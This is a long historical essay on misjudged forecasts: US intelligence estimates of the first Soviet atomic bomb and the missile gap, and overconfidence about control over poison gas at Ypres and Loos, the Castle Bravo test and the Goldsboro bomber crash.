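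Other industrialists gave shorter estimates. On 1 June 1945 DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, told a government committee that the Soviet Union would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant like Hanford if it had the basic plans. James Rafferty of Union Carbide thought it would need at least ten years to build a gas diffusion plant for separating uranium-235 if it had no access to American knowledge, but that stolen plans could cut this to three. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so Carpenter's estimate is the relevant one. It implied 1949 or 1950 at the earliest, and did not support a forecast of 20 years.

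The United States built several kinds of plant at once because it did not know which would work. When the Senate committee asked Groves whether concentrating on one process would save time, he said it would take longer. Houghton calls his error mirror-imaging, because Groves assumed that the Soviet Union would do the job the way the Americans had. The CIA later made a similar mistake. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, it studied Soviet heavy-water production in 1951 without knowing that the Soviet Union had chosen graphite for its plutonium reactor.

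Groves also underestimated what compulsion could achieve. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper asked him to imagine a country that used slave labour and ignored safety. Groves answered that forced workers were useful only for plain physical work, because in a complicated plant anyone could turn a valve unnoticed. He was probably right about complicated plants, but mining low-grade ore and building the plants required a great deal of physical work. Stalin could also direct materials and skilled people to the project while civilians went without.

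Others thought that dictatorship would prevent a Soviet bomb. Bush argued that a totalitarian system suited mass production but not pioneering science, and cited Germany's failure to build a bomb. The persecution of Soviet geneticists, which American journals reported in detail, seemed to support him. But Germany's failure was weak evidence, because its government had never seriously tried. And the Soviet Union was not doing pioneering work, since it was copying a weapon that already worked.

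### Who was watching the Soviet Union?

During the war Groves had controlled both the American bomb project and the intelligence about Germany's. The government broke up that organisation after 1945, and agencies argued over who should get what was left. A directive of January 1947 told each agency to collect scientific intelligence "in accordance with its respective needs". The CIA did not set up an office for scientific intelligence until the last day of 1948. Houghton thinks this division of responsibility was an immensely significant cause of the failure, and perhaps the decisive one.

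The belief in a long monopoly also helps to explain why nobody hurried to repair the system. Officials thought they had years to build a good intelligence service, and without one they kept receiving estimates that supported this belief. The CIA's estimates office produced about 80 papers between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet atomic programme.

The Soviet Union would still have been hard to observe after a reorganisation. The United States had no agents there, the secret police ran the atomic sites, and useful scientific publications had stopped appearing by 1948. But the Bitterfeld reports reached the analysts, who understood what the calcium was for and dismissed the reports anyway. A single powerful office might have done the same, particularly if Groves, who trusted the ore figures, had been running it.

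### How much of the error was avoidable?

In the CIA's summary of 1 June 1947, analysts thought that the Soviet Union had at most a small pilot reactor like the one Enrico Fermi had started in December 1942. The Americans had taken about 31 months to get from that reactor to their first test, so the analysts added 31 months to June 1947 and called the resulting date, January 1950, the absolute lower limit.

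The first Soviet reactor had started up in Moscow on 25 December 1946, and the Soviet test followed 32 months later. The analysts' worst case, a Soviet programme as fast as the American one, was almost exactly right. They began counting five months late because they did not know about the reactor. The remaining three and a half years of error, from January 1950 to mid-1953, came from their belief that the Soviet Union must be slower.

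Some of that belief was reasonable. Spies may have saved the Soviet Union one or two years, and the CIA did not know how much they had taken. The analysts had much less excuse for the remaining error of about a year and a half to two and a half years. These rough figures suggest that faulty reasoning accounted for at least a third of the total error and perhaps more than half.

The historians' verdicts broadly fit this division. Steury blames a general failure to piece the evidence together. So did Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, who complained within a month of the test that the estimates had relied entirely on geology. Gordin is more forgiving, because obstacles like the ones Groves named did slow the Soviet Union, and forecasters missed Stalin's ability to overcome them. This is a better defence of the guesses made in 1945 than of the CIA's estimates after Bitterfeld.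 But Stalin's readiness to sacrifice his people was no secret, and Hickenlooper's question shows that a senator could think of it in 1945.

Hillenkoetter defended the estimates to Congress in October 1949, saying that the CIA had been wrong by only "a few months" and had not been taken by surprise. The test came about ten months before mid-1950, the earliest date forecast, so a government that had prepared for that date would have been less than a year late. The first estimate had also included a warning that such figures were "at best educated guesswork".

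But a test should be very unlikely to happen before its earliest possible date. In July 1948 Hillenkoetter called a Soviet test by mid-1950 only "remotely possible", and one took place before then. If that meant a 5 per cent chance, the forecast's Brier score is (0.05 − 1)², or about 0.90, where 1 is the worst possible score. The CIA also told Truman that month that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than it had thought, yet it kept mid-1953 as the most likely date.

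### From complacency to the hydrogen bomb

American policy had relied on having more time. Groves told the Senate that the world had at least five to seven years to settle its problems before other countries could start dropping atomic bombs. According to a study published by the US Air Force, containment, the policy of patiently resisting Soviet expansion, originally assumed that a usable Soviet nuclear force was about a decade away.

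American estimates soon erred in the opposite direction. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could already deliver atomic bombs to the north-western United States. Burr notes that it had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. The test had shown that the Soviet Union could build a bomb, but provided little evidence of how many it had or how it would deliver them. Without that evidence, the Air Force made an alarmist estimate.

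In April 1950 a government report known as NSC 68 called for a huge increase in military spending. The Soviet bomb also made Stalin more willing to support North Korea's invasion of the South that June, according to Burr. The United States had lost its monopoly, but it still had well over a hundred atomic bombs, far more than the Soviet Union.

Truman's advisers now disagreed about whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful. In October 1949, a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme. Other officials feared that the Soviet Union would build one first, and on 31 January 1950 Truman ordered the work to continue.

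The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon nine months later. The Soviet weapon was small enough for an aircraft to carry, but its explosion was less than a twentieth as powerful as the American one, and its design could not be scaled up in the same way. The Soviet Union tested a design comparable to the American one in November 1955. The American lead in hydrogen bombs therefore lasted nine months or three years, depending on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The lead in atomic bombs had lasted just over four years.

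## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

By the mid-1950s the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs as well as atomic ones, and American officials had to judge how many it could deliver to the United States. Their forecasts were far too high twice in five years, first for bombers and then for missiles. Soviet leaders encouraged both overestimates and were too optimistic about the consequences of their deception.

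### The bomber gap

In 1955 Western military attachés counted the bombers that flew past at a Soviet air show. The historian Tim Naftali, on a panel recorded in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, explained that the Soviets had flown the same aircraft round in a wide loop, so the attachés counted them several times. American analysts combined such counts with the floor area of Soviet bomber factories and forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 long-range bombers by 1961.

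Economists at the CIA then studied Soviet aircraft production and found that the factories could not be making nearly that many bombers. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, who was on the same panel, this puzzled officials because almost all of them assumed that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to disarm the United States in a surprise attack. When the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile in 1957, they concluded that it had given up bombers to build missiles. They therefore treated the evidence against a bomber gap as evidence for a missile gap, and the forecast stayed at 500.

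### From Sputnik to 500 missiles

The Soviet Union began flight tests of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October. The United States first flew an ICBM successfully on 17 December, as the defense secretary reported in *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower*. The Soviet Union therefore led testing by about four months, but it later lost that lead. The first American ICBM was ready for use in September 1959 and the first Soviet one in January 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, by former Senate intelligence staffer Greg Thielmann.

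In November 1957 a commission gave President Eisenhower the secret Gaither Report, a second opinion he had requested on warning of an attack and protecting civilians. The report predicted a year of maximum danger, which Kaplan recalls as 1961, when a Soviet missile strike might destroy so many American bombers on the ground that the United States could not retaliate in strength. The public was soon discussing the report's findings.

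In December 1957, the US intelligence agencies forecast the growth of the Soviet missile force in a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint report in which any agency could record its dissent in a footnote. The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) forecast that the first ten Soviet missiles would enter service between mid-1958 and mid-1959. The Soviet Union could then have 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten.

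The agencies had detected only four launches from the new Soviet test range, and two had carried satellites. The Joint Staff's deputy director for intelligence thought that the real ICBM test programme had not yet begun. The analysts had no direct evidence of missile production, so they estimated what Soviet industry could produce. They assumed that output would rise over 10 to 14 months from six or seven missiles a month to about 40. A steady rise over a year would yield about 280 missiles in that year and 480 in the next, enough to put 500 at launch sites within two years and leave about 260 for tests, training and spares.

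This arithmetic shows only that 500 missiles were possible. The analysts wrote that they had chosen the figures arbitrarily and had no evidence that the Soviet Union planned such a programme. In 1958 they moved the dates back by up to a year and repeated this caveat in a footnote to *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (Office of the Historian). But in public, people compared the number of missiles the Soviet Union could build with the number the United States planned to build, which Thielmann calls comparing apples and oranges.

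It was only in January 1960 that the defense secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the forecasts now described what the Soviet Union would probably do. A weakness of the new method was that it still started from what an American planner would have wanted in the Soviet position. In *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (Office of the Historian, 1960), the analysts calculated that the Soviet Union would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers to be confident of severely damaging American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. They doubted that Soviet leaders would pay for so many, and forecast 140 to 200 by mid-1961. By August they admitted, in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* (Office of the Historian), that such calculations varied too much with the assumptions to be a reliable guide.

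The August estimate set out three possible Soviet programmes, and each agency picked the one it believed. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) give the number of missiles each choice implied for mid-1961. The last two estimates in the table are the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), from June, and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961), from September. From 1960 onwards, the figures are for missiles on launchers or for the launchers themselves.

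| Date of estimate | Main forecast of Soviet ICBMs | Air Force view | Army and Navy view |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Could reach 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| 1958 | Could reach 500 in 1961 or 1962 | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 in mid-1961 | 185 | About 140 |
| August 1960 | 150 in mid-1961 | 200 | 50 |
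| June 1961 | 50 to 100 already in place | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 already in place | About 50 | No separate figure |
| **Number later known** | **About 4 in 1961** | | |

Dwayne Day's *Of myths and missiles* and the historians on the Kennedy Library panel all put the true number of Soviet ICBM launchers at four. John Prados, who was on the panel, says that figure never appeared in an American estimate. Daniel Ellsberg remembered the 1961 estimate as saying exactly four, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists repeats this. But the text of the September 1961 estimate gives 10 to 25 launchers.

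The table also shows that the Army and Navy deserve only partial credit. Their dissents were the most accurate estimates from August 1960 onward, and by June 1961 they were right. But in February 1960 they too expected 140 missiles, about 35 times the true number, so for most of the period the government had no good agency estimate it could have used instead.

### What the U-2 could not show

The CIA's U-2 spy planes flew sporadically over parts of the Soviet Union from 1956 until May 1960, when Soviet air defences shot one down. In August 1960 analysts still could not positively identify any ICBM launch site other than the test range. They decided that the lack of firm evidence for launch sites did not mean there were none, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which includes a review by Howard Stoertz, one of the officers who wrote the estimates.

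The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the evidence consisted of searches that had found nothing, and that setting it aside as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

Suppose, for illustration, that the U-2 had photographed a fifth of the territory where launch sites were likely. If the Soviet Union had built twelve scattered sites, the chance of missing all of them would have been 0.8¹², or about 7 per cent. If it had built only one, the chance of missing it would have been 80 per cent. Finding no sites should therefore have made a large force seem much less likely, even though four-fifths of the territory remained unseen.

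This reasoning assumes that analysts would recognise a launch site in a photograph. If they recognised only half of the sites photographed, the chance of missing all twelve rises to 0.9¹², or 28 per cent. Nobody in Washington yet knew what an operational site looked like, and the Soviets might have begun building after an aircraft had passed, so the photographs could weaken the case for a large force but not rule one out.

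Air Force officers exploited this. Kaplan describes a slide show in which they pointed to a medieval tower in the middle of Siberia and said it could contain an ICBM. Nobody could prove that it didn't. The only possible reply was that a missile with no supplies or command post nearby would be useless.

The rate and success of Soviet tests also misled the analysts. The Soviet rocket flew reliably and launched satellites, so it looked ready for mass deployment. But it weighed about twice as much as the American Atlas missile, depended on railways and burned fuel that crews could not store in it. In June 1961 the Army and Navy argued that building launchers for such a cumbersome weapon would be a major undertaking, and that American intelligence would have noticed it.

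The same agencies did much better with medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States. In August 1960 they forecast 250 launchers for mid-1961, and in September 1961, with better evidence, they estimated 250 to 300. They had plenty of information on the testing, production and training for these missiles. They overestimated the Soviet ICBM force, for which they had to rely on assumptions about industry and motives instead.

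### Who gained from a high number

The Air Force operated the American bombers and ICBMs, so a large Soviet force was an argument for a larger Air Force budget. Air Force officers leaked the highest estimates to journalists such as Joseph Alsop. The companies that built the missiles also stood to gain, but their engineers may have been sincere. Gene Poteat, who worked on missile guidance at Bell Telephone Laboratories before joining the CIA, told the panel that people in the industry really believed the Soviets were ahead. They worked on Air Force contracts and got their information about the threat from the Air Force.

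The services that gave low estimates had interests too. The Army had no long-range nuclear weapons to pay for, and the Navy had lost an earlier contest with the Air Force over bombers. Kaplan says that officials therefore discounted their low figures. Stoertz, more charitably, thought the two services understood the country's aims more deeply. Interests help explain why the services disagreed, but not why the CIA, which had no missile program of its own, also forecast 150 missiles.

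Democrats used the gap to attack a Republican president on defence. In early 1960 Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, refused to tell a Senate committee what was in the new estimate, which projected that the Soviet Union would have 35 missiles by the middle of the year. The United States had 12. Senator Stuart Symington asked Dulles to divide 36 by 12. According to Prados, the next day's *New York Times* reported that the head of the CIA had conceded a three-to-one Soviet advantage.

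John F. Kennedy made the gap a theme of his presidential campaign, saying in October 1960 that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Richard Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, says that CIA briefers had already told Kennedy there was no gap, and Day writes that CIA analysts believed the Soviets had no more than a dozen ICBMs. The official estimates of 1960 support neither claim. Dulles briefed Kennedy on 23 July. Nine days later the intelligence agencies approved an estimate in which Dulles backed the programme that implied 150 missiles by mid-1961. When Kennedy asked him how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles told him to ask the Defense Department.

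Kennedy's warning was therefore consistent with the US government's forecast, although it suited him to believe that forecast. He also argued that if the country had to err, it should "err on the side of security". This rule is reasonable if the only danger is having too few weapons, but less so if a build-up can lead the rival to build more or take risks it would otherwise avoid.

Eisenhower doubted the gap but could not explain why in public. The U-2 was so secret that, according to Kaplan, nobody in Congress knew about it. After the Soviets shot one down, he had less reason to stay silent about the aircraft, but the satellites that were to replace it remained secret. Even publishing everything in the summer of 1960 would not have refuted his critics, because his intelligence agencies expected far more Soviet missiles than actually existed and the photographs did not settle the matter.

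### How the estimate came down

In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite photographed the Soviet Union. It could cover far more ground than an aircraft, but US estimates of Soviet missile strength did not fall at once. On 14 February 1961 Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, dictated a briefing note for Congress. He wrote that the evidence on Soviet missile deployment was so "fragmentary and equivocal" that his office would have preferred to give no numbers. The office included them because the threat was so important.

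Kent's note is relevant to a dispute about whether Kennedy lied. Early that month the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters that there was no missile gap, or that any gap favoured the United States. On 8 February Kennedy told a press conference that it was too early to judge. Reeves calls this a lie, because Eisenhower had told Kennedy the day before the inauguration that the gap did not exist. But Kennedy's answer agreed with what Kent wrote six days later. Even in June, the official estimate of 50 to 100 Soviet launchers exceeded the American total, which was about forty that autumn.

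The large correction came in September 1961, after analysts positively identified ICBM launch complexes outside the test range for the first time. The complexes closely resembled installations at the range, so analysts knew what to look for. They judged that they had good coverage of more than half of the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be, and many of the places they had suspected turned out to be empty. Two of the five confirmed or possible complexes were in places they had not suspected, so they allowed for others they had not found and estimated 10 to 25.

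Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, had also reported that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing. Naftali notes that officials could dismiss one agent as a liar or a double agent, but they could see the photographs for themselves. Tests at the range showed that the Soviet Union was working on a smaller missile. The analysts inferred that in about 1958 its leaders had decided to build only a few of the cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better one.

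The Air Force still disagreed, maintaining that the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers and would soon have hundreds. Day writes that a satellite mission late in 1961 finally showed that no ICBMs were hidden in the unexplored parts of Siberia.

### Why the United States kept building

McNamara's first budgets nevertheless led to a force of 1,000 of the new Minuteman ICBMs. According to Kaplan, the White House had wanted 600, the Joint Chiefs of Staff 2,000 and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and ICBMs, 10,000. When Kennedy asked McNamara why he had chosen 1,000, he replied that he could not get the chiefs to accept fewer. The false estimate had helped to create demands for missiles that continued after the estimate was dropped.

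There was also an argument for building ahead of the threat, because missiles take years to produce and a new Soviet programme might have put the United States behind in four years. Even in the September 1961 estimate, US intelligence expected 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963 and judged that the Soviet Union could then add 100 or more a year. Following Belfield's advice to check whether a rival is racing would have given a mixed answer, since the Soviet Union had skipped one missile to hurry with the next.

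Later forecasts erred in the other direction. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* concludes that the estimates of the 1960s underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force. Those leaders were trying to match a force that the United States had built partly because of the imaginary gap, so their build-up does not necessarily vindicate McNamara's 1,000 missiles. Kaplan thinks the American build-up may have spurred the Soviet one, but acknowledges that others believe the Soviet build-up would have happened anyway.

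### Khrushchev's bluff

After Sputnik, Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son Sergei asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev answered that the number of missiles did not matter much, and that "the important thing was that Americans believed in our power."

Khrushchev was bluffing because he was weak. According to Naftali, Soviet records now available show that Soviet leaders feared an American attack and were not planning a first strike. During the American debate over the gap, Khrushchev's colleagues were discussing domestic problems such as collapsing balconies on new apartment blocks. In late 1959 he decided to cut conventional forces, spend more on consumers and concentrate on strategic missiles that would take years to develop.

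The bluff helped Khrushchev somewhat for a few years. He could threaten the Western position in Berlin as though he were the stronger party, and no American president could safely assume that he was not. Fearon's theory predicts that a state will exaggerate its strength in this way to get a better deal.

Khrushchev knew how few missiles he had. His optimistic error was to expect that he could control what Americans believed and how they acted on it. Instead, his boasts strengthened the case for American missiles, which made the real balance worse for him. Prados says that William Whalen, an American army officer working for the Joint Chiefs, passed secrets to the Soviet Union and had access to the National Intelligence Estimates. If their contents reached Khrushchev, he could see that Americans believed his bluff, and should have wondered how they would respond.

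The United States exposed Khrushchev in October 1961, when Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, made clear in a public speech that the Americans were ahead and knew it. Naftali finds it odd that nobody in the administration proposed telling Khrushchev privately, since the Kennedy brothers had a secret channel to him. He does not call the speech reckless, because officials had thought it through and nobody can know whether Khrushchev would have responded better to a private message.

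Naftali believes that the exposure led to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Khrushchev's strategy had depended on hiding his weakness from the Americans. Once they discovered it, he told his colleagues that the United States would play the same game of strength he had been playing. He then put pressure on it around the world and sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. The state of his forces fits this explanation, since he had few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory but hundreds of medium-range ones that could reach it from Cuba.

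Khrushchev said he wanted to protect Cuba, where American-backed exiles had attempted an invasion in April 1961. Naftali accepts that Khrushchev had several reasons and ranks insecurity first. The choice of nuclear missiles does not show which motive mattered more, because missiles in Cuba would have served both. The speech probably made the gamble more attractive, but the evidence does not show that Khrushchev would have decided against deploying the missiles without it.

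### The opposite error to 1949

The Soviet Union was about as secretive in 1960 as in 1949, and the CIA had no officer running spies there in either year. Yet American analysts first underestimated the Soviets, expecting their first atomic bomb four years later than it came, and then overestimated them, forecasting dozens of times too many missiles.

US analysts treated missing evidence in opposite ways in the two cases. Before 1949 they knew of little Soviet uranium and concluded that there was little. In 1960 they knew of no launch sites beyond the test range and concluded that the Soviets must have hidden them. Their proxy measures also pushed estimates in opposite directions. Uranium ore was a bottleneck, so counting it made the Soviet Union look slow. Estimates based on factory capacity could be too high, because Soviet leaders had chosen to build far fewer missiles than their factories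 could produce.

Soviet behaviour had also changed. Stalin had meant to keep his bomb test secret, but Khrushchev advertised missiles he did not have. After Sputnik, American officials had more to fear from underestimating the Soviet Union than from overestimating it. Stoertz lists the shock of Sputnik and the pressure of defence planning among the influences on the estimates. He adds that analysts saw mid-1961 as the Soviet Union's best chance to gain an advantage, before the United States could protect its missiles in hardened sites. They assumed that Soviet leaders would see the same opportunity and rush to take it.

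Both errors nevertheless involved misjudging the obstacles the Soviet Union faced. Before 1949, analysts overestimated how hard it would be for the Soviets to build a working bomb. After the first Soviet bomb, and again after the first Soviet ICBM and Sputnik, American officials expected a large force too soon because they underestimated how hard it would be to get from one success to a large force.

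## Controlling new weapons: poison gas and nuclear arms

While Khrushchev misjudged his control over the effects of a bluff, other governments have misjudged their control over the weapons themselves. In 1915 Germany released poison gas with too little thought for what would happen when the Allies did the same. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with far more power than predicted because physicists had overlooked a nuclear reaction. For decades, American officials were more confident than the record justified that their organisations would prevent nuclear accidents and false alarms. These errors concerned the enemy's response, physics and organisation, and each needed a different kind of check.

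### Chlorine at Ypres

By the end of 1914 the armies on the Western Front had dug in, and Germany was short of shells. The chemist Fritz Haber proposed releasing chlorine from cylinders and letting the wind carry it to the enemy. Trenches protected soldiers fairly well from bullets and shell splinters, but not from chlorine, which is heavier than air and sinks. The German army requisitioned 6,000 cylinders of chlorine, about half the available commercial supply, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

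The historian Jones (2015) writes in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* that the Germans believed the Allies could not reply with gas because they could not produce enough chemicals. SIPRI doubts that this belief was decisive, since chlorine was among the simplest industrial chemicals to make and Allied factories already made some. It thinks the German high command saw the attack near Ypres, in Belgium, as a battlefield trial and expected little from it. The high command refused local commanders the extra ammunition and reserves they would need to exploit a success. It also left gas cylinders in the front line for more than two months. Deserters told the French about the cylinders, but the French suspected a trick and the British thought the idea absurd.

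SIPRI's account explains the missing reserves better, but if it is right, the trial was badly conceived. Germany would have learned from a failure that chlorine was useless, but if the trial succeeded, the Allies would learn that chlorine worked before Germany was ready to take advantage of it.

Some German officers foresaw that the Allies would retaliate. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, an army commander, worried that the prevailing westerly wind would favour them when they did. According to HistoryNet, every other army commander with a suitable site refused the gas, so it went to Ypres almost by default, although the wind there usually blew towards the German lines. SIPRI, however, reports that the high command chose Ypres after studying the winds. If so, the study helped little, because the first cylinders were ready in mid-February and the troops had to install a second line of them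 elsewhere before a suitable wind came on 22 April.

That afternoon they released at least 150 tonnes of chlorine along six kilometres of front. The French and Algerian troops opposite fled or choked, leaving a gap of eight or nine kilometres in the Allied line. The German infantry followed the gas cautiously and dug in at dusk. Jones estimates that the gas killed between 800 and 1,400 men, far fewer than the 5,000 that Allied propaganda claimed.

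The surprise did not last. Within days Allied soldiers were breathing through wet pads, and in June the British army issued 2.5 million chemically treated hoods. The gas was also dangerous to the Germans themselves. Jones writes that it once poisoned 1,450 of them and killed 138.

### The British reply at Loos

Five days after the first attack, the British cabinet allowed Lord Kitchener, the war minister, to use any such weapon he could get invented. On 25 September 1915 the British released chlorine from about 5,500 cylinders at Loos, in northern France. By then, Germany had been the only country using lethal gas clouds for five months.

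The British then made an optimistic error of their own. Sir Douglas Haig's army had to attack at Loos with too few guns and shells, over ground he considered unsuitable. He was sceptical about gas until he saw a demonstration at Runcorn, where the chlorine drifted as far as the Manchester Ship Canal. The demonstration showed that gas could travel a long way on a good wind, but not whether the wind would be good at the hour the army had to attack.

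On the morning of the battle the air was almost still. Haig consulted a meteorologist, watched the smoke from an officer's cigarette and ordered the release. When the wind seemed to change, it was too late to cancel the order. The gas helped in places. The German chief of staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, later wrote that it had enabled the British to take German forward positions along 12 kilometres. Elsewhere it blew back. About 2,500 British soldiers became gas casualties, though Jones says two-thirds were more frightened than badly hurt. He reports seven British deaths from the gas and no German ones, while SIPRI counts ten British.

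The Germans had waited weeks for the right wind at Ypres, but the British could not wait at Loos because their French allies had demanded the offensive. Over the whole war, the wind favoured the Allies, as Rupprecht had feared. The British carried out about 150 of the 220 gas-cloud attacks and the Germans about 50.

A head start of five months may be worth little in a long war, because a small permanent disadvantage can outweigh a large temporary advantage. Suppose a country gains one unit a month while it alone has gas, and loses *d* units a month once the enemy has it too. The second period lasted about 38 months, from Loos to the armistice, so the country comes out ahead only if 5 is greater than 38*d*, or *d* is below about 0.13. Germany's position was better than this for some time, because its chemical industry led in introducing new gases and both sides came to fire most of their gas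 in shells, which depended less on the wind.

Haber reasoned in much the same way about mustard gas, an oily liquid that burns skin and lungs and stays on clothing and ground for days. He proposed using it in 1917, but is said to have warned that Germany should do so only if it was certain to win within a year, because after that the Allies would have their own and Germany could not make enough uniforms to replace the contaminated ones. Germany first used it that July, and the Allies were producing it within a year. By November 1918 the United States alone could make 1,600 tonnes of chemical agents a month. Germany's chief expert had foreseen that the Allies would respond in kind, but the army went ahead without the quick victory on which his advice depended.

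A government cannot test how an enemy will respond to a new weapon before using it, because the first real use starts the response. But it can ask whether the enemy could make the same weapon and who would benefit once both sides had it. For poison gas in 1915, a government could have answered both questions by consulting a chemical works and weather records.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT (15 megatons), about a thousand times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The planners had expected about 6 megatons, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013) describes 6 megatons as the highest yield they had predicted, so the result was far outside their margin for error.

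A hydrogen bomb works partly by fusing two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. Tritium is expensive and decays within years, so the designers of the Castle Bravo test used a solid compound of lithium and deuterium that would produce tritium during the explosion. The atomic bomb that sets off the explosion floods this fuel with neutrons. When a neutron hits an atom of lithium-6, the atom splits into helium and tritium, and the tritium then fuses with the deuterium.

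Brookings' *Castle Bravo* says that only 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6. Most of the rest was lithium-7, which the designers expected to contribute almost nothing. But a fast enough neutron can split lithium-7 too, producing helium, tritium and another neutron, and fusion releases very fast neutrons. Once fusion began, the lithium-7 also made tritium, which caused more fusion and released more fast neutrons. These split more of the uranium in the bomb, adding to the energy and the radioactive debris.

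This was an error of physics that the designers could in principle have found beforehand, because a laboratory can measure how often fast neutrons split lithium-7. The test corrected the mistake, since anyone who measured the yield knew that the prediction was wrong. The general staffs of 1914 never had such a clear trial of their war plans. But a trial is only safe if the people running it know roughly how large the result could be. The designers were too pessimistic about American power and too optimistic about American control, because the bomb was stronger and more dangerous to bystanders than they believed.

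The fallout had another cause besides the yield. Around midnight before the test, forecasters downgraded the weather outlook to unfavourable, because light and changeable winds had increased the chance that fallout would land in the wrong place. The task force moved its ships 50 miles further out and went ahead. *The Bravo Accident* describes these events but still blames an "unexpected shift in winds". The forecasters may not have expected that exact shift, but they had recognised the danger. The officials apparently judged the remaining risk acceptable, and the low yield forecast must have made that judgment easier.

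Fallout reached 239 Marshall Islanders on three atolls, 28 American servicemen on a fourth and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of the fishermen later died. According to the National Security Archive, the US National Cancer Institute estimated that fallout from American tests may account for up to 55 per cent of cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae. The people of Rongelap returned home in 1957 but left again in 1985, after reports showed that their atoll was still contaminated. The judgement that it was fit to live on had also been optimistic.

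### Sealed bombs and the Goldsboro crash

As a simple safeguard, crews kept the uranium or plutonium for the first American atomic bombs in a separate capsule. Without the capsule, a bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion even if its conventional explosives went off. In the late 1950s the United States introduced "sealed-pit" weapons, with the nuclear material permanently inside. These were ready for use at once, but only switches, pins and circuits now prevented an accident from causing a nuclear explosion.

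Officials were confident in these devices. In March 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", because a bomb would explode only if four separate control mechanisms operated. In August a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". Both statements appear in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). In February 1959 Sandia, the laboratory that did much of the engineering for American nuclear weapons, produced a more careful study. Carl Carlson, the physicist who apparently wrote it, put the chance of a spontaneous detonation at one in 100 million, excluding human error. But he warned that absolute safety was impossible while the bombs had to be ready for use, and that safety was a matter of "playing percentages".

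In early 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Both bombs' arming switches were set to "safe". On the first bomb, the break-up pulled the cords that the crew would have used to arm it, which removed the safety pins. The bomb went through much of its arming sequence and landed nearly intact, but the switch prevented a nuclear explosion. The second bomb fell without a working parachute, so its arming sequence did not get as far. But the impact turned its switch to "armed", which showed that a crash could defeat the device that had kept the first bomb from exploding. The impact also broke the contacts that the second bomb needed to explode.

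In 1969 Parker F. Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe (quoted in KVPR, 2013). According to Arms Control Wonk (2013), Jones found that three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed.

An example with invented numbers shows the weakness in the official reasoning. If each of four devices fails once in 100 times, and the failures are independent, all four will fail once in 100 million times. But when an aircraft breaks up, the same violent forces act on every device. If those forces always cause three of the four to fail, and the fourth still fails once in 100 times, the chance of a nuclear explosion in such a crash is one in 100. That is a million times higher than the first calculation implies. A fifth device would help very little if the same crash caused it to fail too.

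### Why locks came late

The switch at Goldsboro guarded against accidents, but it would not have stopped a crew member who wanted to use the bomb. Preventing that requires a lock that opens only with a key or code held by somebody else. Carlson's study considered several such measures in 1959. The Air Force was planning to put the arming switch under lock and key, and other proposals were a "war-peace" switch behind glass, like a fire alarm, and arming by remote control. President Kennedy did not order coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe until June 1962, and the long-range bombers and missiles in the United States got them later.

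Locks had hardly seemed necessary while the capsule was kept separate from the bomb, since whoever held the capsule controlled the weapon. Sealed weapons removed this form of control just as Strategic Air Command (SAC) wanted some of its force permanently armed and ready to go. Its commander, General Thomas Power, considered the chance of an accidental detonation "extremely remote" and wanted to balance safety with "quick reaction time".

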